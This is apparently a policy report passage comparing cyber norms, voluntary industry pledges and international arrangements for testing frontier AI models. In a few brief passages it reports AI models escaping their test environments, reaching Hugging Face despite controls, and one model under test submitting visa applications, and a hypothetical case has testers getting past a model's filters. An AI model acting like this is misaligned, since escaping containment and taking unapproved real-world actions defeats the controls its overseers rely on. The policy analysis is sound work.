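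Yet the accused states could argue that none of these operations clearly broke the norm. Viasat also served the Ukrainian armed forces, and the law of armed conflict allows attacks on military objectives. WannaCry spread automatically between computers, so its makers may not have intended to hit hospitals. Volt Typhoon has caused no publicly known damage. The argument is weakest for NotPetya, which destroyed data indiscriminately far from any battlefield. Even there, the norm only repeats an existing prohibition in international law, and states disagree about what that law prohibits.

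Public attribution is also an unreliable way to count breaches. Attackers can plant false clues. Governments often withhold their best evidence to protect intelligence sources, so outsiders have to trust them. The 2015 experts said that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government, and that accusers should substantiate their claims.

The table is also skewed because Western governments publish most of the joint attributions and rarely accuse their allies. The Washington Post reported in 2020 that Israel was behind an attack that disrupted an Iranian port, but no group of allies jointly blamed Israel. No such list can include attacks that nobody discovered, or those that a government called off because of the norm, so five operations in a decade could mean either that states ignore the norm or that they usually keep it.

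### The closest thing to a measurement

The 2015 understanding between the United States and China is easier to assess because counts of intrusions exist from before it began. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by hacking to give its companies a commercial advantage. They did not promise to stop spying on each other's governments or armed forces.

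FireEye, an American security company, had tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) counts 262 cases between early 2013 and May 2016 in which a group got into a victim's network remotely. Of these, 182 affected American organisations and the rest were in 25 other countries. FireEye found more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, a fall of more than 90 per cent, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its pledge.

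The timing doesn't fit that explanation well, because the decline began in mid-2014, over a year before the two presidents met. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, but suggested that China may have wanted to avoid embarrassment during the meeting. It also listed several other causes.

American pressure was one possible reason for the decline in Chinese hacking. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking, the first such case against a foreign government's staff, and the decline started soon afterwards. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that John Carlin, a senior official behind the charges, pointed to them when discussing the decline. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on hackers, and by September the press was reporting that he was about to sanction Chinese companies. Fear of sanctions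 may well have produced the US-China understanding too. If so, it makes little sense to try to separate the effect of the promise from that of the threat.

Reform inside China may also have contributed to the decline. Xi was centralising control of military hacking and had launched a campaign against officials who used state resources for private gain. Both would reduce freelance theft by soldiers, regardless of what Xi had told Obama. The largest reorganisation, which created a new branch of the armed forces for cyber and other operations, came only at the end of December 2015, so it can't have started the decline.

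The hackers may also have changed their methods or targets. FireEye described the remaining activity as "less voluminous but more focused, calculated, and still successful". In NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*, a researcher at the Russian company Kaspersky Lab described a flurry of new spying on Russia, India, Japan and South Korea by groups using Chinese-language tools. If hackers had moved on to other countries, American companies would have benefited, but total theft might not have changed much.

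The figures have weaknesses. FireEye could see only the networks it had access to, mainly its customers', and a sceptic quoted by The Christian Science Monitor called the sample small. The monthly chart counts active compromises, so a break-in that lasted for months probably appears several times. The count would also fall whenever victims removed intruders.

More importantly, FireEye counted every kind of intrusion, while the two presidents had banned only theft meant to help companies. FireEye often could not tell whether an intrusion was of that kind, because stolen navigation technology, for example, could help an air force as well as a manufacturer. It described ten cases from the months around and after the agreement in which groups had entered corporate networks. In some cases the hackers had gathered files, apparently to take them, but FireEye did not report seeing trade secrets leave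 any of the networks. It therefore documented a lot of suspicious activity after the agreement but no clear violation of it.

The quiet period didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, publicly accused China of violating the understanding. The next month, American prosecutors charged two men with stealing business secrets for China's civilian intelligence service. They had allegedly broken into companies that manage other firms' computers, which gave them access to many clients at once. China denied it. According to the indictment, the campaign had run since 2014, throughout the apparent lull. If so, FireEye's count fell partly because the hackers changed to a method that the count was bad at detecting.

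Chinese hacking of American companies seems to have fallen. American pressure probably contributed, and the written promise seems to have had a small additional effect that nobody can measure. According to the United States, the promise held for about three years, by which time relations between the two countries had deteriorated badly.

### A newer code for commercial hacking tools

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with companies that sell spyware and other hacking tools. British intelligence says about 100 countries have bought such tools. The process has produced two voluntary documents. The first, *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), asks governments to control exports, vet suppliers and supervise their own use of the tools. The second, from November 2026, contains guidelines for the companies.

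The state code had 21 supporters at its launch, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Communiqué conjoint de la France et du Royaume-Uni*, and now has 27. The communiqué also traces the process back to the Paris Call, an earlier pledge open to companies. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that representatives of 43 countries attended the November conference, but only 14 governments, including the United States, endorsed the company guidelines.

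Governments would find it hard to break the state code. Of its 47 practices, 17 begin with "exploring", usually "exploring opportunities" to do something, and a government could claim to have followed those 17 after holding one meeting on each. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, notes that the code has no way to hold signatories accountable. Alexandra Paulus, a German security researcher interviewed for that article, doubted that governments would accept one, since many of them consider these tools important to national security.

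No one keeps track of what governments have done. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, said that countries are acting at home but have no common way to report it (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). Britain and France run quarterly workshops for signatories and say they intend to monitor progress.

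Israel and India, where several suppliers are based, are among the most important countries that have not joined. The Record reported in 2025 that the companies taking part were not the ones causing concern. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN human rights expert, goes further, arguing that a code for "responsible" spyware makes governments more comfortable using it.

Paulus thinks the small membership is deliberate and sensible, because earlier cyber initiatives collected many signatures and achieved little. Drafting the code also made some governments debate their own use of spyware for the first time. That is a benefit, though it has had little visible effect on the companies' conduct so far.

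### What a binding treaty adds

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, is a treaty with about 80 members, including the United States and Japan. Members must criminalize certain acts, such as breaking into a computer system. They must also be able to preserve electronic evidence quickly when another member asks, and run a contact point that police abroad can reach at any hour.

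An outsider can check most of this, such as whether a country has a law against hacking and whether anyone answers the phone. A committee of the members reviews how well they are carrying out the treaty.

But the treaty helps police catch criminals and does little to restrain a government's own hackers. A member can refuse a request for help that would harm its sovereignty or security, and the countries that Western governments most often accuse of hacking, including Russia and China, haven't joined. Russia objected to a clause that lets foreign investigators obtain data with the consent of whoever lawfully controls it. It promoted a separate UN treaty on cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024.

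The Budapest Convention works better than the norms partly because it is binding, and partly because it requires measures that most governments were willing to take and could prove they had taken. Even if the infrastructure norm were binding, states would still dispute who had caused a blackout.

### Did the norms fail?

*The UN GGE is dead*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, was written after the 2017 breakdown. It argues that "rules must be binding, violations must be punished, and words must mean something," and that the UN process had failed on all three counts. The process later recovered, so the title was premature, but the point about punishment has held up better. Allies blamed Russia for NotPetya in 2018 and blamed it again in 2022 for the Viasat attack.

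Defenders of the norms reply that a shared vocabulary is useful even when some states ignore it. The Pall Mall code, for instance, cites five of the UN norms by their paragraph letters, so its drafters didn't have to negotiate that wording again.

The norms also led to practical arrangements. The 2015 experts recommended a directory of officials whom other governments could call about a serious incident. Such calls could keep two governments from misreading an attack. The UN launched a directory in 2024, and delegates discussed it again in July 2026.

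The best argument for the norms is that they give governments common grounds for an accusation. When the EU blamed Russia for the Viasat attack, it said Russia was violating expectations that all UN members, including Russia, had set. Allies have also become quicker to make accusations. They took about eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya and less than three for Viasat. But two cases are weak evidence that the norms helped, and the war in Ukraine gave allies other reasons to hurry. Governments can also make joint accusations without any norm, by citing international law or describing the damage.

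On balance, the norms have helped governments talk about attacks and respond to them together, but the public record doesn't show that the norms have prevented any.

### What carries over to AI testing

The most useful lesson is to promise things other people can check. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) opens by affirming a "common responsibility" for building safe AI, but nobody could show that a signatory had failed to meet it. It is much easier to verify a promise that a partner institute will receive the release version of each new model at least 20 working days before launch.

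It also helps to start counting before the promise takes effect, and to count only what the promise covers. FireEye's figures were valuable because they began in 2013, but they mixed banned theft with permitted spying. Institutes could keep a simple register of frontier models, recording when each one came out, who tested it first, and for how long. With such a register, nobody would have had to guess which models the White House's September 2026 request affected.

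Noncompliance is easier to detect in AI testing than in cyber operations. A government may never learn that it has been hacked, but UK AISI knew immediately that it hadn't received Mythos 5.1. It was harder to tell who was responsible, because the White House's role became public only weeks later. An institute might also not realise that a developer had given it a weaker version of a model.

The biggest difference between cyber norms and testing partnerships is who makes the promise. Cyber norms restrain states, which can keep most of the prohibitions by doing nothing. In a testing partnership, a company must act for every new model to keep its promise, which takes staff time and may cause delays. The partnership can therefore lapse without anybody deciding to break it. In this respect it is more like the Budapest Convention, whose members must keep a contact point staffed around the clock.

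Unlike states, companies also have governments above them. Cyber norms are voluntary largely because no authority can compel Russia or the United States to accept anything stronger, but a legislature can require AI developers to submit their models, as the EU has in part. The poor record of cyber norms therefore does little to show that voluntary testing must fail, though it is a fairly good reason to have a law in reserve.

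The cyber record applies much more directly to what governments promise each other. Suppose the United States and Britain agreed that neither would obstruct the other's access to a model. That would be a traditional norm restraining two states, and the September request would have broken it. Negotiators would almost certainly add an exception for national security. The 2015 experts protected their governments' freedom of action in a similar way, and a decade later states can still attack a power grid and argue that the norm didn't cover it.

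## Do companies keep voluntary security pledges?

Testing partnerships depend on companies keeping an unenforceable promise to hand over their models. Technology companies have signed public security pledges for years, and they usually carry out the parts outsiders can see, such as publishing a policy. There is much less evidence that pledges have made companies take burdensome steps they wouldn't have taken anyway, partly because hardly anyone has collected any.

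### Three cyber pledges

| | Cybersecurity Tech Accord | Paris Call | Secure by Design pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | April 2018, by Microsoft and 33 other companies | November 2018, by France | May 2024, by CISA |
| Main promises | Protect all customers; don't help governments attack innocent civilians and businesses | Nine principles, including protecting elections and curbing the spread of hacking tools | Measurable progress on seven goals within a year |
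| Signatories | More than 150 companies | About 80 governments and 700 companies, plus universities and campaign groups | 68 companies at launch, about 250 by early 2025 |
| Checks | The group's own annual reports | None on individual signatories | Companies' own public reports |

The Tech Accord's most demanding promise, not to help governments launch cyberattacks on innocent citizens and companies, is also the hardest to check. If a signatory secretly helped an intelligence agency break into a foreign company, neither would announce it, and both could argue that the target wasn't innocent. Public conduct is weak evidence that the promise matters, because companies may act in line with it for other reasons. In December 2020, Microsoft, Cisco and other companies filed a court brief supporting WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company. This fits the promise, but Google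 signed the same brief and wasn't one of the accord's founders.

The Paris Call contains even less that can be measured. France wanted governments, companies and campaigners to back the same principles, and it largely succeeded. The United States stayed out in 2018 but joined in 2021, while Russia and China have not joined. Supporters promised only to develop ways of preventing the spread of hacking tools, a promise a company could keep by attending a workshop. The Call's clearest result is probably the Pall Mall Process, which has produced more pledges. Nobody recorded what companies were doing before they signed, so nobody can show that signing changed their conduct.

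CISA's goals were more specific and included wider use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), fewer default passwords, and fewer flaws of at least one common type. Each company had a year to show progress but could choose how to measure it.

Some large changes followed the pledge. In October 2024 Microsoft began requiring multi-factor authentication for administrators of its Azure cloud service, and a month later Google announced a similar rule for its cloud. It's hard to give the pledge much credit, though, because Amazon had announced its requirement in October 2023, seven months before the pledge existed, and Microsoft was under pressure from a scathing federal review of a Chinese break-in. The pledge may have sped up changes that were already coming. To find out, someone would have to compare the signatories with similar companies that didn't sign.

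Signing CISA's pledge did not make a company's products safe. Ivanti was an early signatory, and in January 2025 hackers were exploiting a serious memory flaw in its remote-access software. The flaw didn't break the pledge, which required only progress. The two officials who had led the programme left CISA that April, weeks before the first signatories' one-year period ended.

### What companies promised in Seoul

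Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. They agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, during training. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain in advance what they would do if a model crossed one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) highlights the strongest promise, which was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company couldn't keep the model's risks below the thresholds. Each company was to publish a safety framework covering these commitments by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

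The signatories of the Seoul commitments promised governments very little. They agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments took part in assessing risks, so a company could keep every commitment without ever giving UK AISI access to a model.

By November 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The other eight included all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu AI and 01.AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the summit, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, so the pledge prompted at most nine of the twelve. But the deadline does seem to have mattered, since *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that companies announced over half of the known frameworks in 2025. xAI published a draft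 in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but took six.

The fact that a company has published a framework is weak evidence that its content is good. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the low scores don't just reflect the limits of what is possible.

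The weakest areas were the ones that would let an outsider hold a company to its word:

- No company scored above 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.
- Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.
- Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and it wasn't clear who would decide.

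Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, not whether they complied, and their standard was stricter than the Seoul text. A company might follow a thin framework faithfully or ignore a detailed one. But the researchers found that vague wording often made it impossible to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an "experimental" release and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, and Google replied that it was keeping them. The two sides could disagree partly because the signatories had not agreed on whether an experimental release counts as deployment.

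### Scoring an earlier promise

The best measurement of whether companies keep their pledges concerns an older one. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies signed over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. It then searches each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for proof that the company had met each indicator.

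The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI met the most, with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed a year later than the first group, met the fewest, with 13. Results varied a lot between promises:

| Promise | Average score | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made images and audio | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and mostly passed automatically; the other half averaged 84% |
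| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |
| Share information with governments | 12.5% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed |

(Model weights are the trained parameters that make a model work. The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but the company scores it describes work out at 17.)

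The last row matters most for testing partnerships. OpenAI and Anthropic passed because of their 2024 testing agreements with the American institute. Google and Microsoft made the same promise in July 2023 but did not sign such an agreement until May 2026.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the rest. The Forum may help its members keep promises, but it's at least as likely that companies already doing this work joined it. Some of the commitments also made little sense for companies such as Salesforce or Palantir, which mostly don't build frontier models.

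Wang and colleagues acknowledge an important limit of their method, which is that it gave no credit for anything a company kept to itself. Except for public reporting, companies had never promised to publish proof, and a company with excellent security around its weights might have good reason to say nothing about it. The scores therefore understate compliance by an unknown amount. They also can't show whether a company acted because of the pledge.

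The two people who scored each company used the same text and criteria, but they initially disagreed in 117 of 480 cases, about a quarter, on whether the public evidence showed that the company had done what it promised. The White House created no process for monitoring the commitments, so nobody was required to settle such questions.

### When companies rewrite the promise

A company can also avoid breaking a pledge by changing it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks over time without a clear justification. Outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat unless the company records what it changed and why.

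Companies that have given reasons for weakening their pledges have usually cited competition. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It promised to announce any such change publicly and to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons, citing global competition and arguing that democracies should lead in AI.

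Anthropic made the most significant change. In 2023 it promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that this would achieve little while less careful competitors continued. It offered more public reporting instead.

Anthropic's argument could well be right, since the world may be no safer if one careful developer stops and four careless ones don't. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, the least careful one sets the standard for everybody. Stelling and colleagues raise this worry about several frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors. A foreign government relying on such a framework would have to watch every other developer too.

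### Six signatures at the White House

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) with President Trump. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed in Seoul, did not sign. The text quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) commits each company to four layers of control:

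1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it doesn't hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

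The wording about hacking was timely. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta had by then joined OpenAI and Anthropic in disclosing that models had escaped their test environments.

Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices. OpenAI's existing controls had failed to stop its models from reaching Hugging Face, so having controls does not mean they are adequate.

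The signatories did not define most of the terms an auditor would need, including which models count as frontier models, what standard the auditor should apply, and what makes an auditor independent of the company that hires it. They agreed to fix problems but set no deadline, and a bad audit does not oblige a company to delay a release. The auditor reports to the board committee and has no stated duty to publish anything or inform a government, and foreign governments have no role.

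In December the companies agreed to dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Form the internal monitoring team | Have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls |
| Hire an external auditor | "Aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee |
| Announce a timetable for technical safety controls | |

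The order is a little odd, since companies have to hire auditors a month before they need any internal standards to audit. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing. Still, the dates improve on most earlier pledges, because on 1 January anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called it "nonbinding". The accord is not legally binding, but the government was willing to put pressure on the companies. Two weeks after the signing, the White House's AI task force took its first "action". It was responding to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*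 (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

### When can a promise hold?

Suppose two rival developers each promise to let outside testers examine every new model before release. Skipping the test gets a product to market weeks earlier. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) treats the race between developers as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all were careful but each gains by being less careful. If the two developers released only one model each, both would be tempted to break the promise. But they release models repeatedly, so a developer that cheats today may lose the other's cooperation later.

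Game theorists call this a repeated game. In each round, which here means each new model, a developer's gain depends on what both do:

- T = 5 if it breaks the promise while the other keeps it
- R = 3 if both keep it
- P = 1 if both break it

The chance that a breach is detected in any round is q. Once a breach is detected, cooperation ends for good and both developers get P from then on. Developers weight the next round by δ (delta) relative to this one, so a δ of 0.9 means that a gain next round is worth 90 per cent of the same gain now.

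A developer that always keeps its promise gets R in every round, which is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, or R ÷ (1 − δ) in total. Call the value of breaking the promise every round V. The developer gets T now. In the next round it faces either the end of cooperation, with probability q, or the same situation again:

V = T + δ × [q × P ÷ (1 − δ) + (1 − q) × V]

Solving for V and requiring that R ÷ (1 − δ) be at least as large gives the condition for keeping the promise:

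δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − R + q × (R − P))

With the numbers above, the required δ depends on detection as follows:

| Chance of detection (q) | Lowest δ at which keeping the promise pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 |

The same condition also rules out cheating just once. Since δ includes the chance that there is a next round, it may be quite low in this industry. If a developer discounts future gains by 10 per cent per round and sees a 30 per cent chance that a rival will win the race before the next round, its δ is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. That developer would keep a promise that everyone can check, but not one where cheating is detected only half the time.

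A larger payoff from cheating also makes promises harder to keep. If being first to market raises T from 5 to 9, the required δ at q = 0.25 rises from 0.80 to 0.92. This could help explain why companies have weakened their promises as competition increased.

The model fits the record reasonably well. Most Seoul signatories published a framework, which anyone can check. The promise to guard model weights scored worst of the eight in 2023, and outsiders can rarely see how well a company keeps it. But the 2023 scores can't really test the model, because they were based only on public evidence, so a promise that is hard to observe would score badly even if companies kept it.

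The assumptions are strong. The model has only two players, their gains never change, and nobody knows which round will be the last. Both players agree on what counts as a breach, but real signatories often don't, and vague wording lowers q even when everyone can see what a company did. The model also leaves out false alarms. If a monitor wrongly reported a breach in 5 per cent of rounds, cooperation would collapse after 20 rounds on average, even if nobody cheated. Real partners would need milder punishments and a chance to explain.

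Punishment is harder to target when more companies are involved. If one of six companies stops testing and the other five respond by doing the same, they hurt the public far more than they hurt the offender. The model leaves out the public's losses. Companies could instead agree to pause together, but Felstead warns that competition law may deter them, because an agreement between rivals to hold back products can look like a cartel. Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

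An outside penalty changes the calculation more simply. Suppose a detected breach also brings the developer a penalty of 4. With q = 0.25, the expected penalty is 1 per round of cheating, which lowers the effective T from 5 to 4 and the required δ from 0.80 to 0.67. Governments can impose such penalties. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, called the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models unprecedented. But those controls had little to do with a broken promise, and a penalty encourages a company to keep its word only if doing so makes the penalty less likely.

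### Do pledges delay laws?

Critics argue that voluntary pledges reduce the pressure for a law, because signing one lets a company look responsible and lets politicians claim that they have acted. The September accord gives this argument some support. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the accord's launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official answer to a series of alarming safety failures. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the accord as companies accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

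But this administration was resisting new AI rules long before the accord, so the accord may be more a result of that resistance than a cause of further delay. Some supporters of light regulation also have reservations about the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

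Some pledges have also become law. Britain published a voluntary security code for smart devices in 2018, but too few manufacturers followed it. Parliament then made the code's most important points compulsory from April 2024, including a ban on universal default passwords. The code gave legislators tested wording, but buyers waited more than five years for protections it had already described.

The Seoul commitment to publish safety frameworks became law faster. California enacted its law requiring large developers to publish them in September 2025, 16 months after the summit. The EU's Code of Practice also requires its signatories to have a framework. Most of the leading developers had already written one, which probably made California's law easier to pass. It may also have made the law less demanding, because legislators mainly required what companies were already doing.

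The companies that made the 2023 White House commitments agreed to keep them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Three months later, President Biden issued an executive order that was supposed to strengthen the commitments by requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody cancelled the voluntary commitments.

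These cases show that a pledge doesn't necessarily prevent a law, but not how often pledges do, because there is no record of laws that nobody proposed. The timing suggests that pledges become law when a legislature wants to act anyway and can use the pledge's text.

Turning a pledge into law can also weaken it. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it's unclear what would count as a violation. A company's lawyers will prefer a framework that is hard to violate, so the threat of a fine may lead to vaguer promises unless the law also specifies what a framework must contain. The same problem would arise with the September accord, whose signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps". Congress could easily copy the four layers into law, but it would still have to decide who may audit a frontier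 model, by what standard, and what happens when the model fails.

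## Which designs for alignment are on offer, and what would make them hold?

Governments that want to rely on each other's tests have to decide who may join, what evidence counts, who checks the testers, and what happens when a member leaves. Four designs are on offer:

| | Bilateral partnerships | Club of evaluators | National laws with common standards | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
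| Who joins | Two governments at a time | Governments that accept shared testing rules, and the evaluators they approve | Any country that passes a law; its developers must comply | Any UN member |
| What members recognise | Mostly information and methods | Evidence from approved evaluators | Evidence that meets the common standard | The body's standards, perhaps its findings |
| Who checks | Each partner, for itself | Other members | Regulators and courts | The body's own staff |
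| On exit | One link disappears | The others stop accepting the leaver's evidence | The leaver has to repeal its law | The body loses access to models built there |

The bottom row is an inference from how each design works.

An invented case makes the designs easier to compare. An American developer plans to release a closed model in the United States, Britain and the EU on 1 April. CAISI finishes testing it on 22 March, which leaves officials in all three places ten days before the release. The model completed 40 per cent of a set of attacks on simulated networks with its filters off, and testers got past the filters in 3 out of 50 attempts. British officials want to know whether those filters would stop a criminal gang attacking British hospitals. European officials also need evidence about loss of control and manipulation, which CAISI didn't test.

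### Partnerships between two governments

The American and British institutes signed the first formal partnership in April 2024. Singapore signed an agreement with Britain that November, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). (The ITU is the UN's telecommunications agency.)

Britain and Canada renewed theirs on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) shows that they were more definite about some subjects than others:

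- They will work on interoperable standards, to allow "recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices".
- They will share more information, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports.
- They will hold regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and evaluation methods.
- They are "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

The recognition under consideration covers security practices, so Canada still wouldn't have to accept a British test result. The two countries first announced a partnership in May 2024, and almost two and a half years later coordinated testing is still only something to explore. Both governments also depend on American companies for most of the models they want to test.

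In the release case, CAISI could send its report to British testers under the 2024 memorandum, but it doesn't have to. If it did, the testers could skip the network attacks and spend their ten days on the filters. They couldn't share the report with EU officials without American consent, so those officials would have only what the developer gave them.

Ten governments would need 45 separate agreements to cover every pair, but only nine if Britain acted as a hub and signed one with each of the others. The others would then rely on Britain's access, which the White House interrupted in September 2026 with a request to two companies.

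Partnerships of this kind are easy to start, because each pair of governments can go as far as its trust allows, but they are also easy to neglect. The British and Canadian announcement contains no notice period and no promise about what happens to shared material if one side leaves. A sturdier version would include both, and a promise that neither government will obstruct the other's access to a model.

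### A club that reuses evidence

Microsoft proposed a wider arrangement in December 2026. Governments would agree on compatible specifications for evaluations, standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators, and would run joint exercises. They could then accept each other's assessments wherever the requirements and methods were equivalent. Each government would keep control of its own requirements and of "consequential decisions", so governments could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

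The signatories of the Paris Declaration could form the membership of an aligned partnership. Nine governments and nine companies signed it on 9 November, including Britain, Canada, France, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The text published by Government.nl commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and to creating a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and results.

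The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States didn't sign the declaration. China, Google and Meta didn't sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. A club that only reuses evidence could work without shared limits, but it would need a definition of a "qualified" evaluator, and the signatories used that word without defining it.

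Suppose CAISI and a few private firms were approved evaluators. London would accept the 40 per cent figure and test only the filters. Brussels would accept the same figure as part of the developer's file. The developer would have hired another approved evaluator in February to study manipulation and loss of control. This design gives the best result in the release case, provided CAISI is allowed to release its report. If the NSA had done the testing instead, London and Brussels might have no results to reuse.

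A club also makes it easier for developers to shop around for a lenient evaluator. Suppose each evaluator has a 20 per cent chance of missing a particular flaw, and their errors are independent. A developer that hires one evaluator then has a 20 per cent chance of a clean report. If it hires three and submits only the most favourable report, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. Members could prevent this by making developers register every evaluation before it starts and submit all the results. They would also need some of the procedures that governments use to recognise tests of other products, especially peer review.

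A government would find it harder to leave a club than a partnership, because its companies would then face repeated tests abroad and complain about it at home. This would press most members to stay, but the United States less so. If the United States left, the others would lose their easiest way to get evidence about most of the leading models. The club would be much stronger if one large market required the evidence by law, as the EU largely does.

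### The same tests in national laws

The most detailed plan for a law comes from OpenAI, which would itself be subject to it. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), the company asked Congress to make CAISI permanent and fund it properly. Once CAISI had the staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend fixes but couldn't block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain its response.

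OpenAI also wants large developers to hire outside auditors every year, under standards that would let one audit serve several countries. Under its plan, companies would "remain free" to give a model to other trusted evaluators before or during CAISI's review. OpenAI didn't mention foreign institutes in that passage, but such a rule would have helped UK AISI a great deal three months later.

*Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027 that would let the US government halt a release it considered too dangerous. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also suggested that by 2029 or 2030 the largest computing resources might belong in a national laboratory rather than at a company.

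Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, considers even this too little. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. He wants every country to license AI companies before they develop a system and again before they release it, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and bar non-compliant companies from its market.

The US and British governments, which are at the centre of the partnerships, have been more cautious. The White House ruled out mandatory licensing under its June order, and Britain's promise to legislate "wherever necessary" commits it to very little.

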